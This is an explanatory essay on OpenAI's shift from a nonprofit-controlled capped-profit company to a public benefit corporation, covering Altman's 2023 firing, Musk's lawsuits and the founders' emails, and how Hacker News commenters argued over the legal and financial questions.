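# Hacker News on OpenAI's For-Profit Restructuring and the Musk Lawsuit

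## OpenAI's nonprofit, its company and the forum

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity set up a subsidiary company to take investors' money, and from 2024 its leaders worked to give that company a more conventional structure with ordinary shares. Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund the charity, sued in 2024 over what he called a betrayal of its mission, and a verdict followed in May 2026. Throughout, commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and startup founders, argued about whether anyone may turn a charity's work into investors' property and whether Musk was the right person to stop it.

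### Hacker News

Hacker News (HN) has existed since 2007 and belongs to Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups. Users submit links, which others vote up and discuss in nested comments, with each reply below the comment it answers. A link and its comments make up a thread. The site's guidelines allow anything that good hackers would find interesting but exclude most stories about politics, crime or celebrities, so Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was a borderline topic.

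Hacker News's basic formula ranks stories on the front page by their points (the votes they have received) divided by a power of their age, so old stories sink unless votes keep coming. The site ranks comments within a thread the same way. Its FAQ lists other factors, including flags from users, a demotion for overheated discussions, and moderators' decisions. The moderator who posts as dang has defended these factors by saying that hot controversies would otherwise dominate the front page. Users can vote down comments but not stories, and only once they have enough karma (roughly their upvotes minus their downvotes). The site fades the text of comments that are voted down. Enough flags can kill a post, which hides it from most readers, but enough users vouching for it can bring it back. Threads close to new comments after two weeks, so each contains a few days of reaction to one piece of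 news, and a commenter whose prediction failed a year later could not return to the thread to acknowledge it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was Y Combinator's president from 2014 to 2019, and for part of that time the forum's moderator reported to him. In September 2015, less than three months before OpenAI's launch, Altman (2015) declared HN an autonomous unit with full editorial independence in *Two HN Announcements*. The moderator would report directly to Altman but could go to Y Combinator's board of overseers instead. Altman has commented on the site as sama, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has commented as gdb. The site's stated policy is to moderate less when Y Combinator or one of its startups is the topic. Altman was thus a familiar figure to many of the people judging him, but none of this is evidence that moderators biased the OpenAI threads.

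The biggest OpenAI thread of 2023, on Altman's dismissal that November, collected 5,710 points and 2,530 comments, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*. In *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal?*, a user called soneca wondered how the story had outscored Steve Jobs's death and become the third most upvoted post in the site's history. Another user, crazygringo, calculated that an average front-page story earned 62.68 votes in the week Jobs died and 145.54 in the week of the firing, so the Jobs story's 4,338 votes would have been about 10,073 in 2023, nearly double the Altman story's total at that point. Others attributed the score to surprise, love of drama, fear of losing access to OpenAI's software, or the Y Combinator connection. The points didn't show whether voters thought the board was right, since people who admired Altman and people who were glad to see him go had voted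 for the same link.

Points measure interest in a link, not agreement with any side. Commenters are self-selected, and the threads don't record what silent readers thought. Long threads run over several pages, so a stored copy may be incomplete, and on the night of the firing the moderator shortened the pages further because the server was overloaded. A thread reliably shows that somebody made an argument on a given date, with the evidence then public. It can't show how many people on HN believed the argument, let alone how many programmers did, and an argument's absence from a stored copy is weak evidence that nobody made it.

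### The charity and the company under it

OpenAI, Inc. is a tax-exempt nonprofit corporation, formed in Delaware in 2015. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, quotes OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which gives its purpose as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology. The certificate says the technology will benefit the public and the corporation will seek to open source it (publish it for anyone to use) "when applicable". Commenters who complained that OpenAI was no longer open could cite that sentence, though "when applicable" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. Amended articles of April 2020 restated the purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most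 economically valuable work.

Donations funded the charity. OpenAI (2024) reports $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from opponents of the restructuring, gives a slightly lower figure, $130.5 million. But by 2019, OpenAI's leaders thought they would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI.

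Their answer was OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit, which OpenAI (2019) announced that March. Investors and employees held stakes in the company and could share its profits up to a cap, which for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. A $10 million investment could therefore return up to $1 billion, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including on decisions about payouts. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the charter came first, even if that reduced their own returns.

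A hundredfold cap is loose, and later investors negotiated their own. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the figure was down to single digits, apparently for new investments, while the press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would double in about four years and grow 38-fold in twenty, so it would limit few investors other than those who made large returns quickly.

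The announcement of OpenAI's capped-profit company drew 269 points on HN, according to Plushcap. It set out the rules that commenters would argue over five years later, but it got only about a quarter of the 1,119 points that went to Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in July 2019.

Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It accepted a cap on its profits, and its contract gave it no right to any AGI that OpenAI built. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that a profit cap has much effect on a technology giant, which often invests to get early access to new tools and a market for its own products. A cap limits neither of these benefits. Weiss also argues that capped investors become more cautious about money because they gain less from a big success, and so are less willing to sacrifice present value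 for safety that might pay off later. The point about strategic investors fits Microsoft well, but the one about caution is harder to see at OpenAI, at least in the first round, where an investor could still hope for a hundredfold return.

Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the structure ensured OpenAI would stay focused on its long-term mission. Six months later, the board used its authority under that structure to fire him.

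### The board fires Altman

Nguyen lists the six members of the nonprofit's board at the time: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. At noon on Friday 17 November 2023, Altman joined a video meeting at Sutskever's request, and the directors fired him. Brockman, the chairman, was not there. Fortune (2023) reported that he lost the chairmanship the same day and resigned a few hours later. In a statement reproduced in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023), the board announced that it no longer had confidence in Altman's ability to lead and reminded readers that OpenAI was "deliberately structured to advance our mission". Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and within days Altman had his job back. Most of the directors who had fired him left.

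Some people on HN thought the board were amateurs. In the thread that soneca started, a user called jxi complained that McCauley and Toner were inexperienced outsiders, and that directors with no stake in OpenAI probably had incentives that didn't match its business. This was a fair description of their incentives, but the complaint overlooked that the arrangement was deliberate. Under the 2019 rules, only directors without a stake could vote when the business and the mission conflicted. Commenters in the main thread made this point on the first night, adding that investors had signed an agreement under which the company had no responsibility to make a profit. They were nearly right about the operating agreement, which Not for Private Gain quoted in a follow-up letter and which put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit".

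The directors had all the formal power that the 2019 documents could give them, but their removal of Altman lasted less than a week. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI's founders had guarded against the wrong people. They had weakened the shareholders, who in an ordinary company can sue directors or vote them out, but had left the nonprofit exposed to "superstakeholders": scarce engineers with a share in future profits, and a supplier that was also the largest investor. These groups could not outvote the board, but OpenAI could not run without them, and the engineers could leave and the supplier could offer them jobs. Weiss similarly argues that even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. This one episode doesn't show how far the employees acted out of financial interest, loyalty to Altman, or irritation at a board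 that had explained itself so briefly.

### What a charity may do, and who can stop it

A charity may own a company. It may also sell its assets, including a company, at fair value and spend the proceeds on its purpose, but it may not transfer them to private persons for free or below fair value. Nobody can buy shares in the charity itself, because a nonprofit corporation has none. OpenAI's charity still exists, so it is wrong to say that it "became" a for-profit company. The dispute is over what the charity gave up and what it got in return.

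Not for Private Gain, whose signatories include law professors and former OpenAI employees, argues that even a fair price would not make up for the nonprofit's loss of control over the company. A charity must use its assets for the specific purpose for which it received them, and in the signatories' view no sum of money would let the nonprofit influence the arrival of AGI as well as control of a leading AI company does. They cited the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey. When the trust tried to sell its controlling stake in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop it, and the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. However, a Pennsylvania ruling does not bind courts in Delaware or California, and the argument depends heavily on the 2020 wording of OpenAI's purpose. Under the 2015 wording, which is about funding AI research for the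 public's benefit, a very large sum of money looks like a much better substitute for control.

Typically, only a nonprofit corporation's directors and the state attorney general have standing, or the legal right to bring a claim, to enforce the directors' duties. Members of the public benefit from a charity but have no personal claim on it, and donors usually have little power to sue over what happens after they give. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, so he could not sue as a director. He would need another basis for suing, such as an argument that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property that its holders may use only for a stated charitable purpose.

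That left the attorneys general, the chief law officers of their states. OpenAI had to deal with two of them because OpenAI, Inc. is incorporated in Delaware and registered in California, where it holds its charitable assets. Delaware's supreme court put the burden of protecting a charity's beneficiaries on the state's attorney general in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), and a California statute gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. Either could act alone, and a donor who disliked their decision would have trouble getting a court to revisit it.

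Both officers' powers over the business would depend on what kind of company it was. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since October 2025, and the nonprofit appoints and can replace its directors. A PBC is a for-profit company with shareholders and a stated public benefit. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit. A charity's directors must instead put the charitable purpose first, and an attorney general can enforce that duty. PBC directors owe no such duty to the public benefit's intended recipients, so it is left to shareholders to sue over a bad balance, and they seldom object when directors favor profit too heavily.

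Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook issued the first Delaware ruling on these duties on 29 July 2026, in a case about a financing deal at a PBC called MPower Financing, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues, 2026). Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value for its shareholders. Cook held that PBC directors don't have this duty, according to *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He dismissed every claim against the directors, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. The ruling protects a board that turns down money for the sake of its mission, but it doesn't give the public a way to sue a board that sacrifices its mission for money.

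In March 2019, when the capped-profit company was new, Brockman answered a question on HN about why OpenAI had not formed a PBC. "We needed to custom-write rules," he replied, giving three examples: a fiduciary duty to the charter, capped returns, and full control for the nonprofit. A PBC has none of these by default. Six years later, Not for Private Gain cited his comment in a footnote.

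## The 2024 lawsuit and the founders' emails

On 29 February 2024, three months after Altman's firing and return, Musk sued him, Brockman and OpenAI's companies in San Francisco Superior Court. Musk was no longer a director, so he sued as a donor to whom the founders had made promises. In his *Complaint*, Musk (2024) alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had reached a "Founding Agreement" in 2015, under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit that developed AGI for humanity's benefit and not for shareholders' profit. It would also be open source unless safety weighed against it, and it would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons.

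Musk pieced together what he called the Founding Agreement from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and from emails; nobody had signed a document by that name. The main email was one of 24 June 2015, in which Altman proposed an AI lab whose technology "would be owned by the foundation". Musk replied, "Agree on all." Neither email settled how much Musk would give or what would happen if the plan changed, and the certificate was a filing with the state rather than a promise to a donor. A commentator at Techdirt, a technology policy blog, wrote that Musk was suing over a contract that did not exist. The commentator thought Musk's best claim might be promissory estoppel, though still not a strong one. Under that doctrine, a court can enforce a promise without a contract if somebody reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so.

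Musk also claimed that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already AGI. Microsoft's license excluded AGI, so the company would have lost its rights to GPT-4 if the court had agreed. As evidence, Musk cited exam results (the 90th percentile on the bar exam, 77% on an advanced sommelier exam) and a paper by Microsoft researchers that called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of an AGI system. He asked the court to declare that both GPT-4 and Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project known mainly from press reports, were AGI.

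This was the weakest part of the suit. OpenAI's definition of AGI is about doing most jobs, and passing exams doesn't show that a system can do them. The Microsoft researchers had themselves called GPT-4 an "incomplete" version of AGI. The licence also left the decision to the nonprofit's board, so a judge would have had to overrule the directors on a technical question. But Musk had a better point about the directors' conflict of interest, which existed whether or not GPT-4 was AGI. The board that decided when OpenAI had reached AGI had just lost most of its members in a fight with Altman, and its new members would be under pressure never to make a finding that would end Microsoft's licence.

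Musk also made a tax argument that did not depend on any promise to him. He estimated that donors get back roughly 50 cents in lower taxes for each dollar they give to charity. If a charity could use donated money to develop a technology and then move it into a company that enriched its backers, he argued, every clever investor would start with a charity. The loophole works fully only if the people who took the deduction also get the shares. Musk got none, and in 2019 he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. The remaining objection is that later investors stood to profit from research that taxpayers had helped fund. How serious that is depends on what the charity received in return.

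The suit was on HN by the next day. An automated digest of the front page, *Elon Musk sues Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI* (2024), counted 121 comments at an early stage and paraphrased two of them. One commenter doubted that OpenAI would live up to its stated aims of public benefit and open source. The other worried about Microsoft's partnerships with AI companies, including the French startup Mistral. Neither this thread nor the one about OpenAI's reply four days later has turned up in full, so the balance of opinion in both is unknown.

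### OpenAI's answer and the second suit

*Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers in court called the suit frivolous and incoherent and the founding agreement a fiction. The lawyers also suspected that Musk wanted discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, so he could see a competitor's technology. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and did not explain why.

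Musk sued again on 5 August, this time in federal court. According to ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI*, he called the case a "textbook tale of altruism versus greed" and alleged that Altman and others had "courted and deceived" him by preying on his fear of AI. Fortune (2024) listed fraud, racketeering, false advertising and unjust enrichment among the new claims, and compared the approach to throwing spaghetti at a wall.

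Musk's fraud claim did not require a contract, but it did require evidence that the founders were already deceiving him when they took his money. Breaking a promise that was sincere when made is not fraud. Musk still alleged a founding agreement but could not produce one. Calderón Gómez, a law professor whom Fortune interviewed, nevertheless thought the case had some merit because courts might dislike the way OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit structure.

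The founders' private emails became important in both versions of the suit. OpenAI published four exchanges in March 2024, many more came out as court exhibits that November, and OpenAI published another batch in December.

### Whether "open" meant open source

In its post of 5 March, OpenAI (2024) announced that it would seek to have all of Musk's claims dismissed. The post included the best-known exchange, in which Musk replied "Yup" to an email from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Sutskever had written that it would make sense to become "less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

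Big Technology's *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* dates Sutskever's email to 2 January 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI's public launch. An email from January can't establish what the founders had agreed in December, and Musk's "Yup" is weak evidence of what he accepted in a message that made several points. But Musk was badly placed to object that his reply was too brief, since his own case relied on "Agree on all". The date also hurt him because, by his own account, he gave OpenAI more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020, practically all of it after Sutskever's warning.

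The June 2015 email is even more awkward for Musk. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gives the full text, including a sentence he did not quote in the body of his complaint, which says the founders would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk agreed to this along with everything else in the email. The certificate of incorporation is equally loose, with its qualifier "when applicable". Anyone who thought the founders had promised to publish everything was wrong, and Musk's own definition of the agreement made an exception for safety.

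Musk alleged that OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret mainly for commercial reasons, and the 2016 exchange does not refute this. Sutskever was responding to an article about safety, which warned that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build a dangerous AI. Musk's "Yup" therefore shows that he accepted secrecy as AI became more dangerous, but not that he accepted it to protect sales. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI had cited both the competitive landscape and safety as reasons for withholding the details, so his claim of a commercial motive had some basis.

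OpenAI's post also left out the end of Sutskever's sentence. VentureBeat quoted the rest from the emails, where he added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Big Technology concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic, which goes a little far because one email can't show what every founder wanted. But Musk had thought about recruitment too. In the HN thread on the November emails, a commenter quoted his advice to Altman about the launch announcement, written the day OpenAI was incorporated: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." If the word "open" misled anyone, it was more likely the public or the researchers who joined because of it than Musk, since Sutskever had told him in plain terms.

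### Musk's own plan for a company

OpenAI also argued that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. In March it relied mostly on its own account, saying that in late 2017 he had asked for majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and had then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. None of the four exchanges published that month came from the 2017 negotiations. Evidence of those negotiations came later, in the November exhibits and in a 13 December post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, in which OpenAI (2024) set out a timeline.

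In the earliest email, sent on 20 November 2015 before the charity existed, Musk told Altman that the planned structure didn't seem optimal and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". (A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.) So he had no objection in principle to a company beside the charity. But he then helped launch and fund a nonprofit, and the idea he had dropped is weak evidence of the terms on which he donated.

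The messages from the summer of 2017 are more damaging to Musk, though some are stronger evidence than others. In his notes of a July meeting, Brockman paraphrased Musk as thinking that a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later, Musk forwarded an article on China's AI ambitions and remarked that it was maybe "another reason to change course". Brockman answered that OpenAI should become a for-profit in 2018, and Musk did not object but offered to talk over a "tentative game plan". On 11 August, after OpenAI's software beat top players of the video game Dota 2, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step. In September he registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

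Musk therefore knew in 2017 that his co-founders wanted a for-profit, and he was working on one with them. The documents are less clear about how much of it he insisted on owning. The figure of 50 to 60% comes from a message in which Shivon Zilis, a go-between, reported how he had sounded. The documents also don't show what the new company would have owed the charity. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) added notes in which Musk discussed moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or "C-corp".

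On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to both Musk and Altman. They told Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so they should not set up a company that would let him make himself a dictator. This supports OpenAI's claim that it turned Musk down for the sake of the mission, since the two men gave that reason at the time, with no lawsuit in prospect. They also told Altman that they did not fully trust his judgment or understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a passage in which they also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their own decisions. Musk could use that admission to support his case.

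Musk answered the same day that they should either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool providing free funding to a startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In his complaint, Musk quoted the ultimatum as proof of his devotion to the nonprofit but left out that he had spent weeks negotiating for control of a company.

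The 2017 plan badly damaged Musk's story that he had always insisted on a pure nonprofit and that the others had betrayed it. But failing to agree on a new arrangement does not cancel an old one, and Altman arguably made a new promise in response to the ultimatum, clearer than anything in the 2015 emails. The problem for Musk is that he gave little money after that promise. He reported giving about $3.5 million in 2018 and a similar sum in 2019, out of more than $44 million in total. By his own account, he also kept donating after OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019. Even if Musk had lost completely on this point, that would not have settled what OpenAI owed the public, because one donor cannot waive a charity's duties by asking for too much.

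The remaining emails concern money. In November 2015, Musk urged the founders to announce a commitment of $1 billion and offered to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". Total donations, including Musk's, came to roughly 14% of the announced figure. If the founders' emails formed a contract, his offer was presumably part of it. In December 2018 he told them they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". This shows that he understood how much money they needed, but he did not say who should own the result.

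Commenters on HN quarreled over an email from early 2018 in which Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk forwarded it to the others as "exactly right". One commenter in the November thread joked that this flattery had launched Karpathy's career and that they hoped to be hired as a director by emailing a billionaire the same way. Tesla had hired Karpathy in June 2017, well before he wrote the email. Another commenter found the joke harsh and thought Karpathy had been right and ahead of his time. Karpathy was right that OpenAI needed far more capital but wrong that only Tesla could supply it, since Microsoft invested $10 billion five years later. His forecast of working self-driving cars in two or three years was also much too early.

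### A rival as plaintiff

Musk started xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in March 2023, so he was already a competitor when he sued. OpenAI has emphasized this. In December 2024 it told him to compete "in the marketplace rather than the courtroom", and its running page on the dispute, *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, attributes his conduct to jealousy, regret at having left, and a wish to derail a competitor.

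One HN commenter, writing after Musk refiled, agreed that Musk was obviously suing mostly to help Grok but defended the suit anyway. The commenter argued that "competitors are supposed to keep each other in check" and that monopolies are bad partly because they lack that kind of accountability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, reached a similar view in *Breaking news* without the economic argument. He judged the facts in the first complaint largely accurate and concluded that "Elon has a point", but declined to predict who would win.

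They were right that a bad motive doesn't make a claim false. Musk's motive doesn't change what is in the certificate of incorporation. It matters more where the only evidence is his word, and a judge or reader has good reason to discount his account of, for example, what the founders told each other in conversation in 2015. It also matters in judging what he asked the court to do. In the first suit he sought an order that OpenAI keep making its research and technology public, and a ruling that would take GPT-4 out of Microsoft's licence. Either would have suited OpenAI's rival xAI very well, even if Musk gave any damages to charity, as he promised.

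The suit was a useful check in at least one respect, because it brought out emails that neither side would otherwise have had much reason to publish. Outsiders could read the founders' doubts about both Musk and Altman, and OpenAI had to defend its history with documents. But a competitor's lawsuit is a flawed way to protect a charity, which the HN commenter didn't mention. Musk could drop his suit whenever it suited him without explaining why, as he had already done once, whereas an attorney general sues on the public's behalf and has to answer for dropping the case.

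## The conversion plan and the attorneys general, 2024–2025

In late September 2024, seven weeks after Musk refiled his suit, the press reported that OpenAI planned to remove its for-profit company from the nonprofit's control. jspann posted the news to HN as *OpenAI to become for-profit company*, and the thread reached 1,346 points. In the top comment, throwup238 complained that nobody seemed to understand nonprofits. throwup238 argued that OpenAI worked like Mozilla, where the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser owns a company that earns the money and pays tax on it. OpenAI's company likewise employed the engineers and owed tax on its profits, throwup238 said, so the plan merely meant "decoupling ownership" of the company from the nonprofit.

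throwup238 was right about the tax, but halJordan replied that the plan was "a control and governance thing". The charity's board had a legal duty to its mission and had fired Altman, and now it was going to lose its authority over him. Another user, seizethecheese, called "decoupling" a strange euphemism for removing an asset worth over $100 billion from a nonprofit. The Mozilla comparison actually helps these critics, because Mozilla's nonprofit owns its company and OpenAI was proposing to end that kind of arrangement. halJordan's account has a gap too. If Altman had already filled the board with loyalists, as halJordan claimed, he had less need to escape from it, although a friendly board can turn, as he had found out in 2023.

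### Charities that turn into companies

Several commenters asked why, if this was legal, anybody would start a company in the ordinary way. "Investment is tax deductible, no tax on profits," tomp wrote, and the founders could convert once the business succeeded. Musk had made much the same argument in his first complaint. The weakness in both is that donors who take the deduction get no shares, and an exemption from tax on profits is worth little to a startup that has none. Another user, xwowsersx, had the same worry at first but decided that OpenAI's story was "more like a warning than a blueprint". Later events fit that view better. The conversion took another thirteen months and required the consent of two attorneys general, and it left the charity with about a quarter of the company and the power to choose its directors, which is more than most founders would want to give away.

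Nonprofit hospitals offered a precedent for conversion, though the charity's share could vary widely. jdavdc, who claimed expertise in nonprofit hospitals, said that conversion deals generally include a new foundation with assets to carry on the original mission. SkyPuncher had worked on a plan to move a startup out of a nonprofit hospital system. The hospital would keep 5% and a board seat, while the new company would get exclusive and irrevocable rights to the technology and the staff would sign new contracts.

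OpenAI published its formal plan on 27 December 2024. It looked much like the hospitals jdavdc described. A PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would own some of the PBC's stock and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that none of this work had any stated connection to AI safety.

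### The price of the charity's share

In the September thread, kweingar asked how assets that came from donations could end up in private hands. lolinder answered that a sale at a fair price might be legal, but there was "basically no chance" of the charity getting $150 billion, the company's expected valuation. lolinder called any shortfall "pure profit derived from the gutting of the non-profit".

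In January 2025 the press put the charity's prospective stake at about $30 billion. The commenter lolinder calculated that the other owners would then gain $120 billion at the charity's expense, but this assumes the charity had owned the whole $150 billion, which it never had. In the same thread, ndiddy said Microsoft had a 49% stake, which would be worth $73.5 billion. Reuters had reported in 2023 that the nonprofit held about 2%, which would be worth $3 billion and leave another 49% for employees and other investors. On those figures, $30 billion is ten times what the charity owned, and the other owners would not gain at its expense.

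However, the 2% leaves out the charity's right to all profits above the investors' caps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI has a nine-in-ten chance of earning its owners $50 billion and a one-in-ten chance of earning them $1,050 billion. The average is $150 billion. If the caps add up to $500 billion, the charity has a one-in-ten chance of collecting the $550 billion above them, which is worth $55 billion on average. Adding 2% of the rest brings its claim to about $57 billion. If the charity were paid $30 billion for that claim, Microsoft, the employees and the other investors would gain the remaining $27 billion. But if the caps add up to $1,000 billion, the charity's claim is worth only about $8 billion, and $30 billion is generous.

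The answer therefore depends on the caps and on the odds of enormous profits. As of November 2025, OpenAI had not disclosed the caps, according to Not For Private Gain, so outsiders could not do this calculation with real numbers. The calculation also leaves out the value of control.

In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, including its control of the company. OpenAI's board rejected the offer, but it was still awkward for OpenAI because it suggested a fair value more than three times the reported $30 billion. However, Musk owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI, so he might have been willing to overpay, and he risked little by bidding if he was sure the board would refuse.

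OpenAI was then raising money at a reported valuation of $340 billion. At that valuation, the $30 billion stake was 9% of the company and Musk's bid was 29%. The charity ended up with 26% and kept the control that Musk had wanted to buy, a much better deal than the one the press had reported in January. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions the bid, and Delaware had hired its own financial adviser, so Musk's effect on the price is a guess.

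### Takeovers and the nonprofit's votes

OpenAI had considered the risk of a takeover before Musk's bid. In October 2024 the Financial Times reported that a key attraction of the PBC form was that it could help block an unwanted buyer. JumpCrisscross posted the article on HN, where comp_throw7 called this "an astonishing justification" for removing the nonprofit's control. The commenter wrote that a PBC might be better than an ordinary company but was not better than a nonprofit.

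comp_throw7 was right. As long as the nonprofit controlled the company, a hostile buyer had no way in. The plan would have created the weakness that the PBC form was then going to repair. It would not have repaired it very well, either. w10-1 pointed out that poison pills, which let existing shareholders dilute a hostile buyer with cheap new stock, work much better. DebtDeflation asked what a takeover defence would even mean when Microsoft already owned 49% and needed only one other investor for a majority. This was a reasonable worry about an ordinary company, but under the 2019 structure no majority of investors could outvote the nonprofit.

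comp_throw7 also suspected that the real aim was to protect Altman, and that the danger he had in mind was less an outside raider than another board that might rightly remove him. A week after Musk's bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend him off. Not For Private Gain observes that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the company, such rights would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. So the power that critics wanted the nonprofit to keep was also useful to the management.

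### The reversal of May 2025

In the September thread, neilv had asked whether early employees, donors, the public, or a regulator had standing to sue. "Everyone has legal standing to sue at any time for anything," lenerdenator replied, confusing standing with the ability to file a suit. bbor, who had consulted ChatGPT, gave a more accurate answer, saying that employees and donors would have to show that OpenAI had defrauded them, but that the government had the real power. Dissenting directors could normally have sued too, bbor added, but the employees had helped push them out.

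On 9 October 2024, about two weeks after neilv's question, Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened a review in response to the news. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents the charity's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". She coordinated with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

Opponents of the plan wrote to both attorneys general. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that building AGI was not itself OpenAI's mission, so the directors would breach their duty by giving up control, even if doing so helped OpenAI build AGI sooner. Nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations separately petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets.

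On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company would still become a PBC, and ordinary stock would replace the capped profits. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

"Huh, so Elon's lawsuit worked?" modeless asked in the HN thread *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025). j_maffe thought it sounded more like "the district attorneys won", meaning the attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's account supports j_maffe, saying that OpenAI changed its plan "after engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings had an interest in taking the credit, but she could also go to court on the charity's behalf, and OpenAI could not easily finish the deal over her objection. Musk's suit and bid may have added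 to the pressure.

Others in the thread thought only Altman had won. lolinder assumed Altman controlled the nonprofit's board and expected him to get the 7% stake the press had been reporting since September. That stake would have been worth $10.5 billion at a $150 billion valuation. OpenAI gives no separate figure for him in its list of shareholders after the restructuring.

richardw defended the change. OpenAI had to compete for money and talent or "they fail on the mission", and it was hard to fight "with one hand behind your back". richardw asked critics to say what they would do in Altman's place instead of repeating that a bad man wanted to get rich. It's a fair challenge, and the need for money was real: other commenters put OpenAI's revenue for the previous year at $4 billion and its spending at $9 billion. In September, refurb had similarly doubted that institutions would commit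 billions to a company where they got a capped claim instead of a share.

But this is an argument for ordinary shares, not for ending the nonprofit's control, so it supports the May plan much better than the December one. It also assumes that OpenAI has to keep competing to fulfill its mission. In its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. bbor had quoted that promise in September as one of the things OpenAI was abandoning.

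### The profit cap and AGI

The longest exchange on the first day was about OpenAI's statement in its announcement that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many great AGI companies. atlasunshrugged took this to mean that OpenAI's leaders no longer expected a winner to take the whole market. phreeza replied that the leaders would say this whatever they believed, because it justified removing the cap and allayed antitrust suspicions.

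Some commenters went further and read the sentence as an admission that AGI was far off. JumpCrisscross argued that an AGI able to improve itself would give its owner an insurmountable lead, so a company that expected many winners must not expect to build one. dingnuts read it as an admission that AGI was "bullshit". the_duke disagreed and called AGI a matter of "when, not if", and bdangubic responded by offering a $1,000 charity bet to anyone who would name a date. foobiekr compared the excitement to the nanotechnology craze of 1986, when people expected that machines able to build anything were only a few years away, and put AGI at least fifty years away.

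Removing the profit cap is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought AGI was a fantasy, because a cap costs investors nothing unless profits are enormous. Leaders who thought so could have kept the cap and lost little. OpenAI's own explanation is weak for the same reason, since competition among many AGI companies would tend to keep profits below the cap. The simplest explanation is that investors wanted ordinary stock and did not want to give up the small chance of a gigantic return.

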